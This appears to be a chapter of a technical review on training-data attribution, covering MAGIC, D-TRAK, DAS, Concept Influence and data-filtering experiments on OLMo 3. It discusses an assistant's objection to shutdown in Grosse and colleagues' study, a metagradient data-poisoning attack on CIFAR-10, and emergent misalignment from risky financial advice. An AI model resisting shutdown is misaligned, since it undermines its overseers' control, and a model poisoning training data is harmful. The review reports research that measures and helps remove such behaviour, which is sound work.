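Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, return to the exact calculation and apply it to models with up to two billion parameters. Most attribution methods predict how models trained without some data would behave on average. *MAGIC* instead predicts how one specific model would have behaved if its data had been different but its initial parameters, batch order and other random choices had been the same. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. It has no irreducible error because only the data varies.

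Write $f(w)$ for the measured quantity after training with the weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$. MAGIC computes all $n$ derivatives of $f$ at the normal weights and predicts that removing a set $S$ of examples will give

$$f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivatives come from REPLAY, an algorithm for computing gradients through training that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Ordinary automatic differentiation would store the result of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small MNIST model. Because the training run is deterministic, REPLAY can recompute earlier states instead of storing them all. It splits the run into $k$ segments and stores only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, splitting it again until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. After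 the backward pass has gone through those states, REPLAY deletes them and recomputes the ones before. For 1,000 steps and $k=10$, it needs to store about 30 states and run four times as many training steps as the original run. The states include the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters, so the method also works with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

In practice, the whole calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each test example. That is far less than the 50,000 retraining runs needed to leave out each CIFAR-10 image in turn, but 1,000 test examples would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

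### The smoothness condition

A derivative is useful for predicting the effect of a change only if it stays roughly constant over that change. Suppose a test loss is $2+0.01\sin(1000v)$, where $v$ is the change in one example's weight. The derivative at $v=0$ is 10, so the predicted effect of removing the example ($v=-1$) is a fall of 10, but the loss always stays within 0.01 of 2. Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences can grow exponentially during training, which suggests how a real network could behave like this.

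Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce infinite or unhelpful derivatives. They measure smoothness by training three times with slightly different, evenly spaced settings and checking whether the trained parameters change in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. For a ResNet-9, training became smoother with wider layers, a scaled-down final output and normalisation before each nonlinearity instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside a square root in Adam's update to stop the derivative from growing without bound.

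They also found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can be enough to make the rest of training smooth. The derivative then doesn't measure the effect of the data used in those first steps. Their language-model tests have a similar limit, because they fine-tune pretrained models and measure only the influence of the fine-tuning data.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compute the LDS for one test example, Ilyas and Engstrom take these steps:

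1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each omitting the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset, with the same seed every time, and record its loss on the test example.
3. Predict each of those losses from the attribution scores.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded losses.

The reported figure is the average rank correlation over test examples. A rank correlation can be high even when the predictions are the wrong size.

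LDS depends strongly on the fraction of data removed and on how randomness is handled. The fraction removed is often half, but in these tests it could be as little as 1%. The SOURCE experiments averaged between 5 and 100 retrained models per subset, while MAGIC's use one model per subset with a fixed seed. An LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.6 that Wang and colleagues reached.

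Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with EK-FAC and TRAK, which approximates the network by a linear model around its final parameters. When they randomly removed 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images), the correlation between the predicted and true losses of a ResNet-9 was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. In the cases they plotted, MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, and those of the other methods were wrong by orders of magnitude.

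### Why the earlier estimates did badly

All the methods were tested against the same retrained models, which shared a seed, so random variation in retraining can't explain why the earlier methods scored so low. When the derivative is accurate and the randomness is fixed, changes in loss are predictable, so much of the earlier failure came from the estimates and the noise. These results don't support the idea that the effect of training data on a network's loss is too chaotic to predict.

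However, the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 probably exaggerates how bad the older estimates are. A method that correctly predicts the average effect over many runs will still look inaccurate when tested on one particular run. The training routines also differed from standard ones where smoothness required it. Ilyas and Engstrom say that for routines that are not smooth, there is no good method of the usual kind, which adds up a score for each example. Some of the early disagreement may have come from networks trained with such routines.

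The evidence also mostly concerns loss. For Gemma-2B, a prediction is correct if it ranks retrained models in the right order by their loss on a question, even if those models all choose the same answer. A few experiments looked at answers. One test of SOURCE used 100 correctly classified test examples and retrained after removing the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods. Engstrom and colleagues used derivatives of a loss to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B. Compared with training on all the data, this raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks. They also used such derivatives to corrupt a small part of CIFAR-10, which cut a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

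These experiments show that loss derivatives can help change a model's answers in a chosen direction. Predicting which answers will change after removing particular training data is harder, and none of the MAGIC tests covered it for model-generated text.

### Larger removals and related examples

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and the decline is visible by the time a fifth of the data is gone. The derivatives are still exact, but they give a linear prediction, and the true loss is a curved function of the weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a different ResNet-9 training recipe and found an average LDS of 0.91 for 1% removals from CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both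 removal sizes. That fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps, at a peak learning rate 120 times lower than in pretraining, so it probably stayed close to linear, which makes it an easy case.

Random subsets are also an easy case. A random 1% of the data contains only about 1% of the examples on any given subject, so the model can still learn the subject from the rest. But finding out what a model would be like without an author's books, or without any examples of refusals, means removing nearly all the related examples together. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that adding up individual effects can be a poor approximation for such sets even when it works for random ones. This happened in the model with two identical examples, where each copy's derivative was tiny but removing both changed the answer.

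Gunn proposes including the higher-order terms. In the three-step run above, adding the separate effects of removing 1 and 2 predicts a final $\theta$ of 3.125, but the true value is 3. The 0.125 difference is due to the second-order term for that pair, and including it makes the prediction exact. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, so Gunn's method does not list them. It repeats training with the weights shifted along random directions, tracks derivatives of several orders at once, and recovers the effect of any chosen removal from the stored results.

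Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as one likes if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. For an error of $\varepsilon$, computation and storage grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as much of each. Unlike MAGIC, the method doesn't require the measured quantity in advance, so a user could ask about a new response after training has finished. So far, the support for its main assumption comes from minimal experiments with a very small language model.

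### Reducing the cost for many test examples

Chen and colleagues try to make MAGIC practical for hundreds of test examples. The backward pass is linear in the vector it starts from, so starting it from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Their method, SPELL, computes a limited number of these sums and estimates each test example's scores as the closest combination of them. Each sum takes one REPLAY run and one extra forward pass through training. The table gives the LDS averaged over 500 test examples.

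| Method | REPLAY runs | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

A fifth of the runs thus gives roughly half of MAGIC's accuracy. At three to five trainings each, 100 runs still require as much compute as 300 to 500 trainings, plus the forward passes.

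Their other method, MAGE, aims to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. With 500 runs for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its overall relative error was below 0.5%, but the average error per image was 45%. The quarter of the images with the largest scores accounted for 99% of the total squared size, so the overall error mostly reflected those images and not the large errors on the rest. MAGIC's exact scores predicted results for the low-influence images nearly as well as for the others, with an LDS of 0.88 against 0.92.

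Some applications measure only one quantity, so they need only modest computation. *GUILD* (2026), for example, applies MAGIC to robots that learn from recorded demonstrations, to estimate how each recording affects a single performance score in the target setting.

### Influence that changes sign during training

MAGIC gives each training example one number for the whole run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that such a number can hide a change in the sign of an example's influence. They trained a small linear network to list the features of eight living things. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. The dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow early on, because both are animals, but raised it once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues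 found this with Bayesian influence functions computed at successive checkpoints, and leave-one-out retraining gave a similar pattern.

They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most at around pass 3,000 and helped most at around pass 6,000.

At the very start of training in Pythia language models, training on opening brackets helped the models learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere. Lee and colleagues then tested whether timing matters for a skill called induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. They trained a three-million-parameter model several times from the same initial parameters and with the same data order, each time quadrupling the weight of induction examples during a different 500-step window. Extra weight in the earliest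 windows delayed the skill or prevented it from forming properly, while extra weight in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made it appear sooner than in an unmodified run.

An unrolled derivative adds up an example's contributions from every step, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the averaging model starts at 0 and trains on the values 2, 4 and 2, again with a learning rate of 0.5. It moves to 1, then 2.5, then 2.25. The first use of the 2 adds 0.25 to the final $\theta$ and the second subtracts 0.25, so the total score is zero even though both uses mattered. Zero is the right prediction for the effect of a small change in the example's weight throughout training. But the separate contributions are more informative for explaining how training produced the final model, and the backward pass already computes them before adding them up.

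## Comparing measured quantities: loss, log-odds and generated output

Even loss predictions as accurate as MAGIC's are not enough to predict what a retrained model will answer. The answer also depends on how close the original model was to giving a different one, and on how the model turns probabilities into text.

### When a change in loss changes the answer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability $p$. The loss is $-\log p$, and the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

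| Probability of right answer | Loss | Log-odds | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.04 → −0.04 | right → wrong |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.22 | 4.60 → 1.39 | right → right |

The loss rises by 0.04 in the case where the answer flips and by 0.21 in the case where it doesn't. If the model always gives its most likely answer, ranking training examples by their effect on the loss puts these two cases in the wrong order. If the model instead samples an answer according to the probabilities, the loss gives the right order, because wrong answers become 2 percentage points more common in the first case and 19 points more common in the second.

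The sign of the log-odds shows which of the two answers is more likely. But the change in log-odds is no better than the change in loss at showing whether the answer flips, since it is −0.08 for the flip and −3.21 for the other case. Identifying a flip requires the starting value as well as the change. With more than two options, positive log-odds still guarantee that the right answer is the most likely one, but it can also be the most likely when its log-odds are negative.

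For a single test answer, the loss always falls when the log-odds rise, so the two quantities rank retrained models in opposite orders. A rank correlation such as the LDS can't distinguish them, except by sign, if it uses one model per subset. They differ in how well a straight line fits them, because the loss flattens out near zero as a model becomes more confident, while the log-odds can keep rising at a steady rate.

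Small changes in loss also add up over a long answer. Suppose a model samples a 20-token answer and gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, as long as the earlier tokens were correct. The chance of an exact match is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the probability falls to 0.90 per token, the chance falls to 12%, although the average loss per token rises by only 0.054.

The total loss rises by 1.08, and $e^{-1.08}$ is 0.34, the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For a model that samples, the total loss on a text gives the exact probability of producing it word for word, so it is a good measure of verbatim copying. A model that always picks the most likely token would reproduce the answer every time in both cases, because no other token can be more likely than one with a probability of 0.90.

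### One completion and a kind of behaviour

Each influence score in Grosse and colleagues' study estimates an effect on the log-probability of one fixed completion. In the shutdown conversation, that completion is 58 words long, and its log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, including those in the opening remark that the news is unfortunate. But only some of these tokens determine whether the assistant objects.

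If $B$ is the set of all completions that count as objecting and $p_y$ is the probability of completion $y$, the probability of objecting is $P(B)=\sum_{y\in B}p_y$. Suppose this is 0.30, and one particular objection has a probability of 0.001. A training passage that doubles the probability of that completion at the expense of other objections raises its log-probability by 0.69 but leaves $P(B)$ unchanged. A second passage that makes every objection 10% more likely raises $P(B)$ to 0.33, but raises the log-probability of that completion by only 0.095. A score based on that completion would be about seven times higher for the first passage, even though only the second makes objecting more likely.

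The chance of a behaviour has a usable gradient when the model samples its text. Since $\nabla p_y=p_y\nabla\log p_y$,

$$\nabla\log P(B)=\sum_{y\in B}\frac{p_y}{P(B)}\,\nabla\log p_y,$$

which is the average gradient over the objecting completions, weighted by how often the model writes each one. One could therefore sample many replies, keep those that object, and average their gradients before computing influence scores. This would still cover only one prompt unless one also averaged over prompts, and the classification of replies would have to be reliable.

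The passages that Grosse and colleagues found suggest that influence scores for a fixed completion can sometimes reflect more than its wording. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring passages all shared short strings of tokens with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the conversation. One described a ship's computer called Hal that is reluctant to part from its crew, and another a man close to death in a desert. These observations cover only the top-ranked passages, and Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the models to see whether removing such passages would make objections rarer.

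### Training gradients that vanish

Replacing the measured quantity changes what an influence score predicts. The training gradient, by contrast, describes how the example changed the parameters, and nothing in the formula justifies replacing it. Several papers have nevertheless obtained better results by replacing it.

TRAK, the method that approximates a network by a linear model, uses the log-odds as the network's output. The usual classification loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class. This is the loss of a logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. If $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds on example $z$, and $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all the training examples, the score for one trained model is

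$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer on training example $i$. The factor $1-p_i$ converts the log-odds gradient back into the gradient of the training loss.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, adapted TRAK to image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. During training, the network learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ that was added to a real image. If $\varepsilon_\theta$ is its prediction, the training loss is the average of $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2$ over many noise samples and noise levels. Zheng and colleagues found that TRAK worked better with the gradient of $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, which leaves out the true noise, than with the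 gradient of the training loss, the more obvious choice. They call this method D-TRAK.

The tests used 5,000 photographs of cars and horses from CIFAR-10, a subset known as CIFAR-2. With gradients averaged over 1,000 noise levels, the LDS on held-out photographs was 0.22 for the training loss and 0.32 for the squared prediction. On newly generated images, the loss scored 0.15 and the squared prediction 0.24. The largest entry of the prediction scored 0.22 on the held-out photographs, no better than the loss.

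All these tests still measured the training loss. D-TRAK's higher LDS therefore means that it ranks retrained models by their loss more accurately, but it is not evidence that the loss is the wrong thing to predict.

The two gradients differ only in how they weight the derivatives of the network's output:

$$\nabla\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2=2(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon)^{\top}\nabla\varepsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2\,\varepsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla\varepsilon_\theta.$$

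If the true noise in one pixel is 1 and the network predicts 0.98, the weight is −0.04 for the loss and 1.96 for the squared prediction. A well-trained network's loss gradient therefore depends mostly on small remaining errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the squared prediction retains more of the information in $\nabla\varepsilon_\theta$, although they say a satisfactory theoretical explanation is hard to give. They also tried mixtures of the predicted and true noise as weights. The mixture that matches the training loss gave the lowest LDS, and LDS rose as the weights moved away from it in either direction.

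Yu and colleagues (October 2026) found the same kind of problem in language models, where it has a simple exact form. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p/p$, and the gradient of the negative log-odds is $-\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. For each token, therefore,

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The two gradients point the same way, but the factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. The tokens that state a fact may be among those the trained model predicts most confidently, and they would then contribute little to a document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradient of each training token with the log-odds gradient. In most methods they also averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document, so that irrelevant tokens couldn't dilute them.

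On the query side, they always measured the log-odds of a one-token answer. Using the loss instead would multiply every training document's score by the same number, so it would not change the ranking of the documents. The choice between loss and log-odds can change the ranking for a longer completion, because its tokens have different probabilities.

### A benchmark with invented facts

Yu and colleagues tested these changes by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on made-up facts that it can't have learned anywhere else. In one task, the documents describe new functions that always return the same value. In another, they describe rules for sending objects to one of two queues, depending on a single property. For each question, the researchers measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method ranks among its top $N$, with $N$ ranging from 1 to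 50. In one version of the function task, they added an equal number of distractors, one-line texts that look like the test question but concern another function.

The table gives average recall for 50 facts. In each cell, the score before the arrow uses cross-entropy over the whole document, and the score after uses log-odds and the top ten tokens. TrackStar is an influence method that scales gradients to equal length, and BM25 is a standard search formula that matches words.

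| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all tasks and dataset sizes, the gains for six methods ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient product. The gains were much smaller for the routing rules, where BM25 beat every gradient method. Log-odds scores favour tokens that match the answer, but they seem to reflect more than word matching. Each distractor ends in the same answer token as its paired document, and the gradient product and EK-FAC still ranked the real documents above the distractors.

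Recall measures how well a method finds the right documents, which isn't the same as predicting the effect of removing one. When several documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them can have little effect, as with duplicates. This might explain some of the drop in TRAK's recall from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50.

The log-odds gradient also does not appear in the derivation of an influence function, since the model never trained on that loss. It may work because a network's gradient on a document was large while the network was learning the fact and small afterwards. Removing the factor $1-p$ would then restore some of the document's earlier importance. This can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn, which sums gradient products from eight checkpoints, still had a recall of only 0.21 on the function task with cross-entropy.

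Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining check on a different dataset. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples and chose 50 facts that the model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained with eight seeds. Retraining without removing any examples gave 86% accuracy on the 50 facts.

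| Removal chosen by | Fall in accuracy, original score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Gradient product | 7 points | 22 points |

For TRAK, the original score is the one with the factor $1-p_i$. These results are stronger evidence than the recall figures because they are based on the retrained models' answers. They also cast doubt on recall as a measure of influence. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25's selection contained 76% of the marked examples, and removing it lowered accuracy by 15 points. TRAK's log-odds selection contained only 24% of them, but removing it lowered accuracy far more.

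Removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, so part of the damage was not specific to the 50 facts. This is probably because some of the removed examples show the general pattern of an answer, such as naming a town when asked for a birthplace. Accuracy on other types of fact changed by at most 4 points.

### Attributing a change in output

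Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that attribution should measure something other than the loss. The loss compares a model's prediction with the truth, so a change in loss compares two models only indirectly. For example, if the true noise in a pixel is 0 and the prediction moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the squared loss stays at 0.01 even though the prediction has changed by 0.2.

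Their score, DAS, estimates the average squared change in the noise prediction for a generated image:

$$E\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon_{\theta_{-i}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after training without example $i$. At each denoising step, the model predicts a normal distribution over slightly cleaner images. When two models use the same variance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is proportional to the squared distance between their noise predictions. The score is therefore a measure of how far apart the two predicted distributions are.

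To avoid retraining, Lin and colleagues first approximate the change in output as $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the noise prediction for the generated image and $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters. They then estimate $\Delta$ with one step of Newton's method. Treating the output as a single number to keep the notation simple, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the noise prediction on training example $i$, $r_i$ the prediction error there, and $H=\sum_i g_ig_i^{\top}$. The score is

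$$\left\lVert\frac{J\,H^{-1}g_i\,r_i}{1-g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}\right\rVert^2.$$

The product $g_ir_i$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss, up to a factor of two. Unlike D-TRAK, this formula keeps the training gradient and changes only the measured quantity. The denominator removes the example's own contribution to the curvature, as Koh and colleagues' correction does for duplicates.

Squaring discards the direction of the change, so adding up individual scores can misstate a group's effect. If removing either of two examples would shift an output by 1 in the same direction, their scores add up to 2, but the squared change from removing both is 4. If the shifts are in opposite directions, the scores still add up to 2, but removing both changes nothing. The method assumes that influences add up, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

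The table gives the LDS on generated images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and ArtBench contains paintings. The number after ArtBench's name is the number of artistic styles in the training set.

| Data | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
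| ArtBench-5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

DAS does best throughout, but the LDS here again compares predictions with the retrained models' training loss. The table therefore provides no direct support for the claim that DAS tracks generated images better. Lin and colleagues defend the choice with an algebraic argument. If $\varepsilon_m$ is the prediction of a model retrained on a subset, expanding the squares gives

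$$E\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2-E\lVert\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon\rVert^2=E\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon_m\rVert^2-2E\big[(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon_m)^{\top}(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_m)\big].$$

They argue that the last term is zero because the retrained model is the best possible predictor of the noise, so ranking models by change in loss gives the same order as ranking them by change in output.

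This argument cannot hold in general. If the last term were always zero, removing data and retraining could never increase the loss on an image. The change in loss would also measure the change in output perfectly, so there would have been no reason to invent DAS. The last term vanishes for an ideal predictor on average over the whole data distribution, but not necessarily for a particular image. In the one-pixel example, it is −0.04 and exactly cancels the squared change in output.

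A separate test compared the generated images directly. The researchers removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest for a generated image, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. On CIFAR-2, the distance between the old and new images was 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for DAS. On ArtBench-2, where Zheng and colleagues compared compressed versions of the images, the distances were 168, 188 and 204. This is better evidence for DAS as a guide to output, because the test doesn't use the training loss to judge the result.

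### Loss changes and image changes in the same retrained models

Lin and colleagues also made the comparison most relevant to whether a change in loss follows a change in output. They generated 60 images with a model trained on CIFAR-2, then retrained the model without 1,000 randomly chosen training images and generated each image again from the same random seed. For each pair of images, they recorded the distance between the pixels and the average differences between the two models' losses and between their noise predictions.

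Image distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.257 with the difference in loss and 0.485 with the difference in noise predictions. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 7% of the variation in image distance using the loss and about 24% using the noise predictions. The two pairs with the smallest differences in loss, 0.0007 each, were among the five pairs whose images had changed most.

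With 60 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.00 to 0.48 for the loss and 0.26 to 0.66 for the noise predictions. Because the intervals overlap, it is uncertain whether the noise predictions do better. It is clearer that the loss does poorly, since even the top of its interval leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Noise predictions also have a built-in advantage, because the model builds the image from them step by step.

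Random variation between training runs is less of a problem here than in most retraining experiments, because the question is whether models with a larger difference in loss also produced more different images, whatever made the models differ. Pixel distance is a crude measure of behaviour, though. Moving a horse slightly to the left changes many pixels, while a small change to its head might matter more to a viewer. Lin and colleagues describe a more meaningful change in a thought experiment. A model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat, and after retraining without cats it generates a dog from the same seed. Each model may have the same loss on its own image, in which case comparing those losses would show no change.

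That example involves two different images, whereas an influence score concerns the loss on one fixed image. The retrained model's loss on the original cat image would probably rise. The loss on a fixed output can show that the output has become less likely, but not what the model generates instead.

The same comparison would be straightforward for a language model that refuses some requests. For each retrained model, a researcher would record the loss on a fixed refusal and the share of sampled replies that are refusals. A high correlation between the two would support using loss-based scores for refusals, while a low one would count against it, no matter how well the scores predicted the loss.

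### Attributing an internal direction

*Concept Influence* avoids the dependence on a single response by replacing the loss with a quantity inside the network. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for example by training a simple classifier on the activations. If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations at one layer for the input $x$, and $v$ is the direction, the measured quantity is $v^{\top}a(x)$. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is $J_x^{\top}v$, where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the activations, so the influence of a training example $z$ is, up to sign and scale,

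$$v^{\top}J_x\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function and takes about as long. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence on a loss.

Faster versions follow from cruder approximations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and the product of the test and training derivatives with another identity matrix, leaves

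$$v^{\top}\nabla_aL(z),$$

the component along $v$ of the training loss's gradient with respect to the activations. The test input has dropped out of this formula, so the ranking is the same for every prompt. A related method compares the activations for the training response with those for the response that the model would have written itself, and took 142 seconds. The simplest version just measures how strongly the training text activates the direction. It took 57 seconds, but it can give a high score to text that the model would already have produced, which would teach it little.

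An internal direction is still only a proxy for behaviour, since a lower activation may leave the reply unchanged, just as a change in loss may leave the most likely answer unchanged. The direction is also fixed in advance, while training can change how the network represents a trait. Suppose $v$ picks out the first of two hidden units, whose activations are 5 and 0. If the units swap places along with all their connections, the measured quantity falls from 5 to 0 but the network's output stays the same. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap units exactly, but smaller shifts of the same kind would make the score less reliable.

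Experiments are therefore needed to test whether $v$ represents the intended behaviour. *Concept Influence* fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, removes the training examples with the highest scores, and retrains. Another language model then rates how "evil" the new model's responses are. Concept scores gave better results than influence on a loss for all four training datasets.

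## Changing the training data and observing language-model behaviour

*Concept Influence* retrains a model without the highest-scoring examples and then judges its responses, which tests every link from training data to behaviour at once. If the behaviour becomes rarer than it does after random removal, the scores are useful for that behaviour. If it doesn't, the result alone doesn't show which link failed. Several groups ran such tests on language models in 2025 and 2026, and the results differ sharply between behaviours.

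### Filtering seven behaviours out of OLMo 3

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours that OLMo 3 7B picks up in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. OLMo 3's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Rosser and Lee started from the version that had completed pretraining and "mid-training", a stage of 100 billion tokens with a high share of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To save computation, they fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the published fine-tuning data.

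The researchers chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions.

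Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples for each behaviour in several ways. They used EK-FAC influence scores and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They also compared how fine-tuning had changed the activations on each training example with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour. Finally, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate every example. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of examples and repeated the fine-tuning, then did the same with the top 25% in a second round. As a baseline, they removed the same number of examples at random.

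Targeted removal of 10% of the training data reduced refusal but did no better than random removal on the other behaviours. Removing 25% had little more effect. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that run had probably failed, because the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour. With 100 questions per behaviour, the tests could have missed a small effect but would have detected the disappearance of a behaviour.

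The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Removing 2,500 examples did not make the phrase rarer, whichever method was used to choose them. Yet only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling".

For the both-sides behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed more and more data in order of the language model's ratings, and the behaviour declined. But it declined just as much when they removed examples at random. They needed this random baseline because comparing only with the unfiltered model would have made filtering by rating seem to work.

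### A test with a known cause

Rosser and Lee tested whether the methods could find harmful data, since the failures above would mean little if they could not. The test used emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad response makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the half of the mixture that the method selected and retrained the model. The misalignment rate is the share of the model's answers that are misaligned when it is asked eight questions 100 times each.

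| Removal chosen by | Financial examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe work when the harmful data has a distinct source, so their failure on the broad behaviours is evidence about those behaviours, not just about the methods.

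EK-FAC did not clearly beat random removal. Its misalignment rate was 1.8 points lower, but with about 800 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. It may have left the most damaging examples in the data, although random variation between training runs could explain part of the gap between the two methods.

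The test was also easier than the main experiment, because financial advice differs in topic from general conversation and the removal was large enough to take out every harmful example.

### Behaviours that appear without relevant data

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and on reasoning and science problems alone. Refusal did not increase. The other behaviours all appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after full fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems leaned liberal and presented both sides of an argument. If unrelated data is enough to produce a behaviour, there may be no small set of responsible examples to find by ranking the data.

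Refusal, by contrast, depended on particular examples. Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal. The resulting model refused more often than one fine-tuned without the top 10%. Removing such examples lowers refusal and adding them raises it, which is good evidence that these examples cause refusal.

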